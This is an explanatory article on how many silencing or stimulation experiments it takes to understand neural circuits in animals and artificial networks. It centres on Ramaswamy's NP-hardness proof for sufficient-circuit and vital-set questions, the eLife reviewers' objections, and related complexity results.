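# How many interventions it takes to understand a neural circuit, and what small perturbations leave unknown

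## What an intervention experiment is, and how many there could be

A neural circuit is a group of connected nerve cells, or neurons, that together turn an input into an output, such as the smell of food into a movement towards it. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models, contain circuits in much the same sense, except that their neurons are numbers computed from other numbers. Neuroscientists and researchers who study the insides of AI models use the same kind of experiment to find out which parts of a circuit cause which behaviour. They change some of the parts from outside and observe what happens.

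A *unit* is any part that the experimenter can change separately, such as a neuron, a brain area, a transistor or a component of a language model. An *intervention* sets the activity of one or more units from outside, by silencing, stimulating or replacing it. *Challenges of understanding brain function by selective modulation of neuronal subpopulations* (Kumar, Vlachos and colleagues, 2013) traces the methods from surgical lesions, through cooling, drugs and electrical stimulation, to optogenetics. The older methods tend to affect most cells in the area. With optogenetics, researchers put light-sensitive channels into chosen cells, then switch those cells on or off with light.

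The *readout* is the behaviour or output by which the experimenter judges the effect. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, uses the simplest kind, a yes or no. The experimenter silences some neurons in an animal that has learned to signal when it recognises an odour, then checks whether it still signals correctly. This readout discards a lot of information, so an animal that answers correctly but half a second late counts as unaffected.

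The way neurons are silenced also affects the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that setting twelve selected neurons of a small language model to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city over a wrong one by 27%. Replacing their values with the ones they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Each neuron had nearly the same value whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons held information specific to Paris.

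### Why recordings do not settle causes

Microscopes can now record the activity of nearly every cell in a small worm's brain, and we can read every value in an artificial network. These recordings show which units are active along with a stimulus or behaviour, but generally not which units cause the behaviour. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) uses two small networks to show why.

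In one example, a unit's activity closely tracks some fact about the input, but all its outgoing connections have strength zero. Researchers recording from the circuit would single this unit out, yet removing it changes nothing. In the other example, a unit carries no information about the fact but acts as a gate. When the unit is at zero, the output depends on the fact; when it is strongly negative, the output stays at zero whatever the fact. Removing the unit leaves the gate permanently open, which changes how the output depends on the fact, even though researchers would not have noticed the unit from its activity alone.

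Recordings are still useful for choosing targets. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained networks on biased data and measured how much information about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, flowed along each connection. Cutting connections with larger flows reduced the output's bias more. But they showed this only for the networks they tested, and they needed the interventions to show it.

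### Counting the combinations

Suppose a system has n units and an experimenter can either silence each one or leave it alone. Each unit doubles the number of possible combinations, so n units allow 2^n. Twenty units allow 1,048,576 combinations. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but they allow about 8 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

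Experiments that change only a few neurons at a time are a tiny fraction of that total. In the worm, there are 302 ways to silence one neuron, 45,451 ways to silence two and 4,545,100 ways to silence three. At one experiment per second, the singles would take five minutes and the pairs under thirteen hours, but the triples would take more than seven weeks, and a worm lives for two or three. In larger animals, the experiments would take even longer relative to lifespan. Ramaswamy compared lifespans with neuron counts and found that most of the species studied have more neurons than seconds to live, so even silencing each neuron once at that pace would take longer than the animal's lifetime.

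Leaving each unit on or silencing it gives two conditions per unit, the fewest possible. If the experimenter can also stimulate units, each has three conditions, and twenty units give about 3.5 billion combinations. Varying the strength and timing multiplies the number again. Lee, Chen and Daniels (2021), in *Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans*, call an exhaustive protocol for the worm impossible because there are so many combinations, and instead study very small changes, for which pairs suffice. Each count also applies to only one system in one state, so a new input can require a new set of experiments.

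Published totals can count the pairs of neurons measured rather than the interventions performed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, which at first sight is about half the possible pairs. The experimenters activated a neuron and recorded how others responded, so one intervention yielded measurements for many pairs. Finding out what happens when two neurons are silenced together requires separate experiments.

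### A circuit of three units

Take a behaviour that needs unit A and, besides A, either B or C. Three units give eight combinations:

| A | B | C | Behaviour occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | active | yes |
| silenced | active | active | no |
| active | silenced | active | yes |
| active | active | silenced | yes |
| silenced | silenced | active | no |
| silenced | active | silenced | no |
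| active | silenced | silenced | no |
| silenced | silenced | silenced | no |

If a behaviour needs unit A and at least one of units B and C, then B and C are *redundant*, because either can stand in for the other. An experimenter who silences one unit at a time will see the behaviour fail only when A is silenced, and will wrongly conclude that B and C are idle.

The results from the intact system and the three single silencings fit sixteen different rules, because each of the four remaining rows could turn out either way. If silencing more units can never bring back a lost behaviour, the behaviour must fail in every row with A silenced. That leaves only the row with B and C silenced, which one more experiment would settle. This assumption can be false in a brain, where many neurons inhibit others and silencing an inhibitor may restore activity that an earlier silencing had removed.

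A *sufficient circuit* is a set of units that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. In the table, the sufficient circuits are A with B, A with C, and all three together. The two pairs are *minimal*, because neither works with a unit removed, and *minimum*, because no sufficient circuit is smaller. A *vital set* shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, so silencing the whole set abolishes the behaviour. A alone is vital, and so are B and C together.

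An *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that the effects of changing fewer units do not predict. Write Δ for the loss that an intervention causes, 1 if the behaviour disappears and 0 if it stays. For a pair the interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses:

I(B,C) = Δ(B,C) − Δ(B) − Δ(C) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

For A and B it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and likewise for A and C. Silencing all three causes a loss of 1, whereas the single losses and the pair interactions add up to 2, so there is an interaction of −1 among the three, which corrects for counting the same loss twice. With a, b and c standing for 1 when the unit is silenced and 0 when it is active, the whole table fits into one line:

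loss = a + bc − abc

The *interaction order* of a term is the number of units in it, so bc has order two and abc has order three. In general, a table of 2^n rows becomes an expression with 2^n coefficients, so rewriting it saves nothing unless most of the coefficients are zero or negligible. Here, five of the eight are zero.

Researchers can fill in the whole table for small groups of units. Yavuz did so for twelve neurons at a time, which makes 4,096 combinations. Three small language models answered questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz overwrote neurons with the values they had taken when the model answered only the first step. Overwriting all twelve switched the model's preference from the final answer (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba) in 28 of 32 cases. The smallest group that did so had one to eight neurons,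 depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, each of two groups with no shared neurons switched the preference, much as silencing either A or both B and C abolishes the behaviour in the table.

Only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed an interaction above the threshold, though measurement noise could hide weaker ones. This is encouraging for the use of simple experiments, but it covers only twelve neurons, which Yavuz had picked beforehand for their effects. A full table for twenty-four neurons would have nearly 17 million rows.

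*FlyHack* (2026) reports a less encouraging case in ten models of the fly's visual system. It removed each connection on its own and ranked the connections by the size of the effect. When only the top-ranked connections were kept, a model needed a median of 320 out of 604 to reproduce its intact response to at least six of eight moving patterns. If the ranking amounted to a description of the circuit, the top few would have been enough.

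### Early warnings, and what a large count proves

Neuroscientists noticed the problem before anyone proved a theorem about it. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) argued against the idea that computers would soon simulate, and so explain, the human brain. Living systems have a great many different components, and understanding them completely would require probing a large fraction of the interactions between them. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, Koch estimated that this would take some 10 million years for the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex, drawing on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Koch's proposed solution was modularity. If components form groups that work as wholes, only the interactions between groups need testing.

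Kumar and colleagues argued that in a chain where activity runs one way, from the first population of neurons to the second and then the third, changing one population at a time reveals what each contributes. If the third population also connects back to the second, the experimenter has to change those two both separately and together. Most of the brain beyond the first stages of sensation and the last stages of movement has such loops. For N populations, they wrote, one would have to change each population alone and every combination of 2 to N − 1 populations.

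Their figures for this are too high because they used Bell's number, which counts the ways of dividing a set into groups. It is 52 for five populations, 203 for six and 115,975 for ten. Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Embedded nerve cells hold the key to brain activity* (2013), a press release on the paper, repeated the last figure as more than 100,000 experimental setups. The number of ways to choose which of n populations to silence is 2^n, which is 32 for five populations and 1,024 for ten. Their warning still holds, because 2^n soon exceeds what any laboratory can test, but a laboratory could test every combination of ten populations given enough time.

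Kumar and colleagues suggested using control theory to get around the large number of possible interventions. Given the wiring and a linear model of the activity, researchers can calculate a small set of "driver" nodes that can be used to steer the network between states. Knowing how to steer the network is useful in medicine, but this approach largely leaves aside what each part contributes.

A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Ramaswamy's example is finding the shortest route on a map. If roads join every pair among 20 towns, there are about 17 million billion routes from one given town to another that visit no town twice. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of towns, so about 400 here. It works outwards from the start, finding the shortest routes to the nearest towns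 first. Once it has the shortest route to a town, it can discard every longer route there, along with all the routes that would have continued from those longer ones.

Some circuits also need few experiments. Suppose that exactly one of the worm's 302 neurons is indispensable for a behaviour and the others make no difference. The experimenter silences half of them. If the behaviour disappears, the neuron is in the silenced half, and otherwise it is in the other half. By halving the remaining candidates each time, the experimenter can find the neuron in at most nine experiments, although the full table has 8 × 10^90 rows.

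Now suppose that the behaviour survives every combination of silenced units except one, and nobody knows which. Each experiment that leaves the behaviour intact rules out one combination and gives no information about the others. With 20 units, finding the exception with certainty takes 1,048,575 trials in the worst case, and about half a million on average if the combinations are tried in random order. Neither a cleverer design nor a faster computer reduces the number of trials needed, as long as the yes-or-no readout is the only source of information. A recording of the other units or a wiring diagram might help, because it could provide information about untested combinations.

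Assuming that silencing more units never restores the behaviour might also help, within limits. Under that assumption, if only one combination stops the behaviour, it must be the one with every unit silenced, and one trial confirms it. But a slightly different circuit can satisfy the assumption and still require a large search. Suppose the behaviour survives whenever fewer than ten of the twenty units are silenced, fails whenever more than ten are, and survives every choice of exactly ten except one. Finding that exception means searching among 184,756 choices of ten.

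### Experiments and computing time

Discussions of neural circuits often conflate the number of experiments needed to find out what a system does with the computing time needed to answer a question about a system already described. In the search for the one bad combination, the difficulty lies entirely in the number of experiments, since each result is trivial to read. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) study the opposite situation, in which every neuron, every connection, and the rule by which each neuron fires are known at the outset. No more experiments on the animal are needed, but computing the smallest sufficient circuit from this description may still take impractically long.

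The number of experiments needed is still connected to the computing time needed. Ramaswamy points out that a computer with a full description of the circuit can simulate each experiment in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. A short series of experiments that always gave the answer could therefore be turned into a fast program, so if no fast program exists, no such series exists either. This argument assumes that choosing the next experiment is also quick, because an experimenter with a full description and unlimited computing power could find the answer without doing any experiments.

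A method is "fast" here if its number of steps grows *polynomially*, meaning that it stays within some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Growth is *exponential* if each added unit multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor, as with 2^n. For 302 units, n² is 91,204 and n³ is about 27.5 million, and a computer can easily handle either number of steps.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomially many steps, whatever the input. *NP* is the class for which a yes answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. Whether a circuit contains a sufficient circuit of 40 neurons is an NP problem, provided that one run of the circuit is short. Anyone who claims that it does can name the 40 neurons, and one experiment that silences all the others will confirm or refute the claim. Finding those 40 neurons may take far more work.

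A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A polynomial method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore solve everything in NP, including hundreds of problems that people have tried and failed for decades to solve in polynomial time. Because of those failures, most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, NP-hard problems have no polynomial method, but a method between polynomial and exponential, with a number of steps that grows like 2^√n, would still be possible.

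NP-hardness describes the *worst case*, the hardest systems of a given size. It rules out a method that is fast on every circuit, but there could still be one that is fast on most circuits, or on all those that evolution or training produces. Ramaswamy's 2019 proof shows that several questions about sufficient circuits and vital sets are hard in this worst-case sense. It does not show whether a worm's circuits are among the hard ones.

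## A proof that some circuit questions are intractable

Ramaswamy imagines an experimenter with far better tools than any laboratory has. The experimenter studies one animal that has learned one task, knows every connection in its nervous system, and can stimulate or silence any set of neurons while recording all of them. Each experiment also gives the yes-or-no readout, and the experimenter can use the results to choose the next experiment. A question that is too hard to answer under these conditions is also too hard to answer with less capable tools.

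The imagined experimenter has only one animal because nervous systems differ between individuals. The animal must start every trial in the same state, since tiredness, learning or chance could change which neurons matter. Ramaswamy (2018), in *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits*, had assumed an "oracle", an imaginary device that resets the circuit to exactly the same state before each trial.

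Neuroscientists don't agree on what it means to understand a circuit. Ramaswamy instead proposes a test: anyone who comprehensively understands how a circuit produces a behaviour should be able to answer six questions in polynomially many steps.

1. Which k neurons form a sufficient circuit, if any k neurons do?
2. Which k neurons form a minimal sufficient circuit, if any k neurons do?
3. Which neurons form a minimum sufficient circuit?
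4. Which single neurons are vital, meaning that they belong to every sufficient circuit?
5. How many minimal vital sets of k neurons are there?
6. Which k neurons form a minimal vital set, if any k neurons do?

All six questions have short answers. Ramaswamy left out requests such as "list every sufficient circuit", because the list could be exponentially long, and the task would then be hard just because the answer takes so long to write out.

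### From a graph to a circuit

Ramaswamy shows that the first question is hard by translating CLIQUE, a problem known to be NP-hard, into it. A *graph* is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A *clique* is a group of vertices in which every pair shares an edge, like a group of people who all know one another. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a given graph has a clique of k vertices.

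Ramaswamy turns the graph into a circuit. A *sensory neuron* fires once when the stimulus arrives, and the firing of a *motor neuron* counts as the behaviour. Between them is one *interneuron* for each vertex. Every interneuron receives input from the sensory neuron and sends output to the motor neuron, and two interneurons excite each other wherever the graph has an edge. The connection strengths produce three rules:

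- When the sensory neuron fires, every interneuron that the experimenter has not silenced fires too.
- After that, an interneuron fires again only if at least k − 1 of the interneurons connected to it have just fired.
- The motor neuron fires if k interneurons fire twice in a row, or if all the interneurons in the circuit fire at once. Fewer than k interneurons can never make it fire.

For example, suppose a graph has five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Its only clique of three is the triangle 1, 2, 3. With k = 3, the circuit has seven neurons, and the question is whether any set of five is sufficient. The set must include the sensory and motor neurons, so the experimenter has to choose the other three from the five interneurons, and there are ten ways to do this.

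Suppose the experimenter silences neurons 4 and 5. The stimulus makes 1, 2 and 3 fire. Each then receives spikes from the other two, which is enough to make it fire again, so the motor neuron fires. If the experimenter silences 1 and 2 instead, the stimulus makes 3, 4 and 5 fire. Neuron 4 receives spikes from both 3 and 5 and fires again, but 3 and 5 each receive a spike only from 4 and don't fire again. The motor neuron doesn't fire, because one spike in the second round is too few.

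| Active interneurons | Edges among them | Spikes in the second round | Behaviour occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1, 3, 4 or 2, 3, 4 or 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | no |
| any of the other six triples | 1 | 0 | no |

The same reasoning works for any graph. If k interneurons are active, all of them fire a second time only if each has an edge to the other k − 1, which makes them a clique. A sufficient circuit of k + 2 neurons therefore exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices.

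A fast method for finding sufficient circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly. Given a graph, one could write down the corresponding circuit, apply the method and read off the answer. Writing down the circuit takes little time because it has only two more neurons than the graph has vertices. Since CLIQUE is NP-hard, the first question is too.

Ten triples are easy to check by hand, but a graph with 302 vertices, as many as the worm has neurons, has about 1.5 × 10^18 sets of ten vertices. Checking them all at one per second would take about 47 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe.

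These circuits have unusual anatomy. Every interneuron excites its neighbours, every connection between interneurons runs both ways, and a large clique in the graph becomes a large group of neurons that all connect to one another. Ramaswamy shows that the proof does not depend on any of these features. Adding neurons, some of them inhibitory, can lower the proportion of two-way connections, provided that each added neuron has too few links to affect the outcome. Replacing direct connections with small chains of relay neurons breaks up the large groups. These changes make the circuits look more like nervous tissue, but they are not evidence that evolution produces such circuits.

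### The other five questions

The same circuit settles the second and third questions, because it never has a sufficient circuit of fewer than k + 2 neurons. Any sufficient circuit with k + 2 neurons is therefore both minimal and minimum.

For the question about single vital neurons, Ramaswamy adds a pair of neurons that help the motor neuron fire when exactly k interneurons fire in each of the first two rounds. The behaviour now occurs only if the active interneurons form a clique of exactly k, or if all the interneurons are active. In the five-vertex example, the vital neurons, which are those common to every sufficient circuit, are 1, 2, 3, the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Without the edge between 1 and 2, the graph has no triangle, so the behaviour needs all five interneurons and the number of vital neurons rises from five to seven. Anyone who can list the vital neurons can therefore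 tell whether the graph has a triangle.

In this circuit, silencing neuron 4 alone abolishes the behaviour because it leaves four interneurons active instead of three or five. Silencing neuron 5 as well restores the behaviour. Neuron 4 is therefore not vital, although silencing it alone suggests that it is. Ramaswamy wrote in 2018 that the vital neurons are exactly those whose silencing abolishes the behaviour. If that were always true, one experiment per neuron would find them all, and the fourth question would be easy. It is true in circuits where silencing more neurons never restores a lost behaviour, so the question is hard only because some circuits lack this property.

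The first three questions are hard even with the property. Every connection in the original circuit is excitatory, so silencing more neurons can only remove spikes.

For the sixth question, Ramaswamy starts from a different NP-hard problem, HITTING SET, which is to find a small group of people that includes at least one member of every committee on a list. In the circuit, each person is a neuron in the first layer. Each neuron in the second layer represents a committee and fires only if all of that committee's members fire. Any second-layer neuron can trigger the motor neuron, so to abolish the behaviour through the first layer, the experimenter has to silence at least one member of every committee. Ramaswamy gives each committee k + 1 neurons in the second layer so that silencing k neurons there cannot abolish the behaviour.

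The circuit for the fifth question consists of k copies of the circuit for vital neurons, side by side. Each copy contains a hard problem of its own, so the whole circuit is still hard to analyze despite having the modularity that Koch had hoped would make living systems manageable.

### More neurons than seconds

Ramaswamy compares neuron counts with lifespans for the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, the mouse, the octopus, the marmoset, the rhesus monkey, the chimpanzee, the human and the elephant. Most of these species have more neurons than seconds to live. The comparison assumes one experiment per second with no breaks.

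Ramaswamy uses a round figure of 100 billion neurons for a large brain. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds, or one for every forty neurons. He also considers experiments that last a tenth of a second, in case some neural signal could stand in for the behaviour, but even then there would be four neurons for every experiment. The worm is an exception, with time for more than 4,000 experiments per neuron.

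The comparison assumes that every experiment uses the same animal, though it does not depend on whether P equals NP. Laboratories routinely pool results from many animals, which works as far as their circuits are alike. One experiment can also record thousands of neurons, but in the comparison it counts the same as one that yields a single yes or no. The lifespan limit does not apply to a simulated or artificial network, which does not age and which researchers can copy.

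### How much the proof rules out

Ramaswamy's proof that the six questions are NP-hard rules out general methods that take polynomial time, unless P = NP. It does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that no general method can answer them with a sub-exponential number of experiments. For example, the proof does not exclude a method that takes 2^√n steps, which for 302 neurons is only about 170,000.

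Showing that the questions take exponential time requires a stronger assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem whose input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each condition mentions at most three variables, and the question is whether some assignment meets all of them. With v variables, there are 2^v possible assignments. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δv) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) describes this as a more quantitative version of the assumption that P and NP differ. If the hypothesis is true, CLIQUE also takes exponential time in the worst case, and so does Ramaswamy's first question.

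This hypothesis may be false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that OpenAI released a preprint on 26 October 2026 with a subexponential method for 3-SAT, and that Anthropic independently reported one later that month. If the reported bounds hold, either method refutes the hypothesis. The title of *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) implies that the refutation is settled, but it isn't an independent check of the proof. A refutation would not make P equal to NP, and the six questions would remain NP-hard, but it would remove the usual reason for saying they take exponential time.

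Experimenters often look for a small sufficient circuit in a large nervous system, so it also matters how the running time grows with k. Trying every set of k vertices takes roughly n^k steps (*Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More*, 2024). This is polynomial for any fixed k, so the NP-hardness of CLIQUE depends on letting k grow with the graph. But even with k fixed at 10, a search over 302 neurons would take about 6 × 10^24 steps, which is impractical.

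Some problems have algorithms whose running time is a function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n. Molter's example is Vertex Cover, which asks for k vertices that touch every edge and takes about 2^k steps times a polynomial in n. If the running time were 2^k × n steps, a search for ten neurons among 302 would take about 300,000 steps. The hypothesis in Molter's title, FPT ≠ W[1], implies that CLIQUE has no such algorithm. Ramaswamy's translation turns a clique of k vertices into a sufficient circuit of k + 2 neurons, so under this hypothesis no such algorithm can find small sufficient circuits either. Molter uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover some of the bounds that researchers had based on the exponential time hypothesis.

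#### Experiments or calculations

Ramaswamy's abstract refers to the number of experiments, but the proof applies to experiments and computing time combined. The experimenter in the proof knows every connection, so in the five-vertex example they can find the triangle from the wiring diagram alone. For larger circuits, the proof does not rule out that a few experiments could be enough if followed by centuries of computing.

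If an experimenter sees only the readout, there is a minimum number of experiments they need, whether or not P equals NP. Suppose 302 interneurons excite a motor neuron. Ten of them contribute 1.05 each and the rest contribute 1, and the motor neuron fires when the total reaches 10.5. Any eleven active interneurons will make it fire, and nine never will. Ten will only if they are the ten strong ones, because nine strong ones and an ordinary one add up to 10.45.

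Suppose the experimenter can only silence interneurons and see whether the motor neuron fires. A test with more or fewer than ten active interneurons doesn't help identify the strong ones, because its result is the same whichever ten are strong. A failed test with exactly ten active rules out only that set. Finding the strong ones can therefore take about 1.5 × 10^18 tests. In a similar circuit with 151 strong interneurons, there would be about 4 × 10^89 sets to test.

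If the experimenter could measure how strongly the motor neuron is excited before it fires, activating each interneuron on its own would reveal the strong ones in 302 experiments. The huge number of tests is needed because the readout is yes-or-no, and the circuit is otherwise very simple.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife sent Ramaswamy a decision letter on 30 June 2020. The reviewers considered the issue extremely important and the approach reasonable, but they worried that most neuroscientists would ignore the paper. They asked for changes on three points.

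They first objected that the worst case may not be the typical case. They noted that 3-SAT, although NP-complete, is hard only for a narrow range of parameters. They also pointed out that real brain circuits might be easy even in the worst case. The misunderstanding came partly from the phrase "in general", which means "in the worst case" to a computer scientist but "most of the time" to a neuroscientist.

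This objection is right about the proof. Ramaswamy had acknowledged that the analysis covers only the worst case, but argued that, because the hard circuits look rather simple, circuits with more complex tasks should be at least as hard. That does not follow, because the circuits are simple to describe but their difficulty depends on the graph. Many graphs, including the one with five vertices, give circuits that are easy to analyse.

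The reviewers also thought the circuits too abstract and asked for more realistic ones, ideally some where the questions are easy and some where they are hard. Their suggestions included a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise, a simple circuit that Hopfield and Brody published in 2000, and deep networks, for which they suspected the questions could not feasibly be answered. For some of these circuits, they wrote, "perform the task" would have to mean reaching a certain level of performance. They expected the questions about the weighted-sum network to be answerable in polynomial time, and wrote that "one should worry" if they were not.

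Whether they were right about the weighted sum depends on the inputs. Suppose the error is the average squared change in the output when some inputs are silenced. If the inputs vary independently around zero, silencing each one adds a fixed amount to the error. The experimenter can measure these amounts one by one and start by silencing the inputs that add the least.

If some inputs are correlated, the same question can be NP-hard. Suppose that silencing any one input adds the same error, and that certain pairs are positively correlated, so silencing both adds some extra error. If the permitted error is exactly what s uncorrelated inputs would add, the experimenter can silence s inputs only if no two of them are correlated. In a graph with an edge between every two *uncorrelated* inputs, this means finding a clique of s vertices. The question can therefore be hard even for a single layer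 of addition, though the correlations among real inputs may make the search easy.

The reviewers also had a third objection, to using the six questions as a test of understanding. Neuroscientists more often use "understanding" to mean having a short description of what a circuit computes and the algorithm it uses. Someone can understand a circuit in this sense without being able to answer any of the six questions. The letter gives the example of a *synfire chain*, a series of groups of neurons in which the simultaneous firing of each group makes the next one fire. Someone could explain how activity travels along the chain without knowing the smallest number of neurons that would keep it going.

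Conversely, someone may know that interneurons 1, 2 and 3 are sufficient in the five-vertex circuit without knowing why. The six questions test whether someone can predict the effects of silencing. Such predictions are useful for choosing targets, but explaining the computation requires more.

The preprint also mentions synfire chains as an example of how theory can reduce the number of experiments needed. If researchers know that a behaviour depends on such a chain, they can infer that silencing any whole group of neurons in it will stop the behaviour. They can therefore identify each group as a vital set without searching for it. This inference requires good evidence that the circuit is a synfire chain.

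Ramaswamy gave an online talk about the work on 2 October 2020, three months after the letter. The talk's abstract said that comprehensive understanding needs exponentially many experiments "in many cases", where the preprint had "in general". The new wording is more careful, but the proof still does not show how many circuits are hard. Ramaswamy's publication list, last changed in March 2021, includes the paper only as a 2019 preprint. In April 2024, bioRxiv showed no version later than the one posted in May 2019, and no journal publication. The posted version therefore lacks the more realistic circuits that the reviewers asked for. Sharma and Srivastava's proof, also from 2020, strengthens the result for fully known circuits but also applies only to the worst case.

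### What a few experiments can find

Ramaswamy also describes a weaker goal that takes very few experiments to reach in any circuit. The behaviour occurs with every neuron active and does not occur with every neuron silent, so if an experimenter silenced the neurons one by one in some order, the behaviour would have to stop at some step. Ramaswamy calls the set of neurons still active just before such a step a *quasi-minimal* circuit.

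Binary search quickly finds a point in the list where silencing one more neuron makes the behaviour disappear. The experimenter first silences the first half of the list. If the behaviour survives, the search moves to the second half, with the first half still silenced. Otherwise it continues within the first half. Each experiment halves the stretch left to search, and the behaviour always survives silencing every neuron up to the start of that stretch but not up to its end. For 100 billion neurons this takes about 37 experiments. Silencing more neurons may restore the behaviour and destroy it again several times along the list, but the search still finds one of the points where it disappears.

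The method guarantees only that the next neuron on the list is necessary to that set; the others in the set may not be needed. If the first neuron on the list is the only sensory neuron, silencing it stops the behaviour, and so does silencing any longer stretch of the list that starts with it. The search then returns the entire brain as its quasi-minimal circuit. This fits the definition, but the 37 experiments have identified only one necessary neuron and have not shown which of the other 100 billion are needed.

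Removing neurons one at a time gives a much better result and takes one test per neuron. The experimenter silences each neuron in turn, leaving it silent if the behaviour survives and reactivating it if not. If silencing more neurons never restores a lost behaviour, the neurons still active at the end form a minimal sufficient circuit. Each of them was necessary when the experimenter tested it, and silencing others afterwards cannot have made it unnecessary.

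A minimal circuit need not be a minimum one. An example is a graph made up of a triangle and a separate ring of four vertices, with k = 3. Each interneuron in the ring has two neighbours, so all four fire twice in a row and trigger the motor neuron. If the experimenter tests the triangle first, the ring keeps the behaviour going and all three of the triangle's interneurons end up silent. Every interneuron in the ring is then necessary, which leaves a minimal circuit of six neurons, counting the sensory and motor neurons. Testing the ring first would have left the triangle and a circuit of five, but the experimenter cannot know this in advance.

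If silencing more neurons can restore the behaviour, a single pass may not even find a minimal circuit. Suppose neuron X blocks the behaviour and neuron Y normally inhibits X. Silencing Y lets X block the behaviour, so the experimenter keeps Y. Silencing X then leaves the behaviour intact, so the experimenter leaves X silenced. With X silenced, Y is no longer needed, but the experimenter has already marked it as necessary.

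A second pass would remove Y. Further passes eventually leave a circuit from which no single neuron can be dropped. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which deals with circuits in artificial networks, reports that this takes on the order of n² tests. For the worm, it could take up to 45,753 tests, compared with 302 for a single pass.

Even then, removing two units together may leave a working circuit. Suppose one neuron excites the output, another inhibits it equally strongly, and the behaviour requires the output to stay within a narrow range. Silencing either neuron alone pushes the output out of range, but silencing both leaves it unchanged. Removing units one at a time will therefore always keep both. For the same reason, Ramaswamy could not say whether there is always a quick way to check that a given sufficient circuit is minimal.

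Some circuits can be searched faster because few of their neurons matter. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) used a published simulation of a fly walking circuit. The circuit has 148 neurons, including three interneurons, and removing any one of the three stops the simulated walking. The method silences a large group of neurons at once. If the simulated walking continues, the method removes the whole group. Otherwise, it splits the group and tests the parts. In five of seven runs, it reached a circuit of 148 neurons within 66 to 97 tests.

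In the ideal case, the number of tests grows as the number of necessary neurons times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Finding three necessary neurons among 1,000 candidates would then take on the order of 30 tests instead of 1,000. Mahdavi and colleagues state that their simulations do not meet the conditions for this scaling, because silencing more neurons sometimes improves the result. They therefore report the smallest circuits they found without claiming that no smaller ones exist.

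They also replaced the yes-or-no readout with a permitted loss of performance, much as the eLife reviewers had suggested. With a loss of 0.05 allowed on their scale, they found only one circuit of 148 neurons that qualified. At 0.10, other circuits of about the same size qualified too. Which neurons count as sufficient can therefore depend on a threshold that the experimenter chooses.

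## Networks whose every connection is known

Researchers studying artificial networks already have most of what Ramaswamy gave his imagined experimenter. They know the strength of every connection, and they can read or overwrite any unit and start every trial from the same state. They can still run out of computing time. If a circuit has loops, even checking whether it produces the behaviour can take impractically long.

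### Will the output neuron ever fire?

Sharma and Srivastava studied this question in circuits of simple neurons that all update together, one step at a time. Each connection has a weight, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. At every step, a neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that fired one step earlier, and it fires if the total reaches its threshold. At the start, only the input neuron fires. The problem is to decide from the full wiring whether the output neuron ever fires after that.

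They proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a computer can check candidate answers one by one, reusing the same memory for each. "Complete" means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Even if P equals NP, there might still be no fast way to predict the output neuron.

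A little memory is enough because a circuit of n neurons has only 2^n possible states, and each state determines the next. If the output neuron hasn't fired after 2^n steps, the circuit must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A computer can therefore simulate the circuit for that long and answer no if the output neuron still hasn't fired. For 302 neurons, it would need to store only the wiring, one bit per neuron, and a step counter of about 302 bits, but it might need to run for 8 × 10^90 steps.

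The difficulty does not depend on highly connected neurons or finely tuned weights, since the neurons in the proof have at most six connections each and their weights are whole numbers from −2 to 2. In Ramaswamy's circuit, by contrast, the motor neuron received a connection from every interneuron. Sharma and Srivastava contrast their result with a 1996 result by Maass, who showed that a fixed network of spiking neurons can carry out any computation if given the right weights.

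### How loops make a small circuit run for a long time

Two neurons that excite each other can pass a single spike back and forth forever, so that each fires at every other step. Sharma and Srivastava use such a pair for the last digit of a binary counter. The next digit comes from a neuron that fires for two steps and then stays silent for two, the one after that from a neuron that switches every four steps, and so on. Extra neurons do the carrying. After a short delay, a counter with n digits runs through every binary number from 0 to 2^n − 1, one per step.

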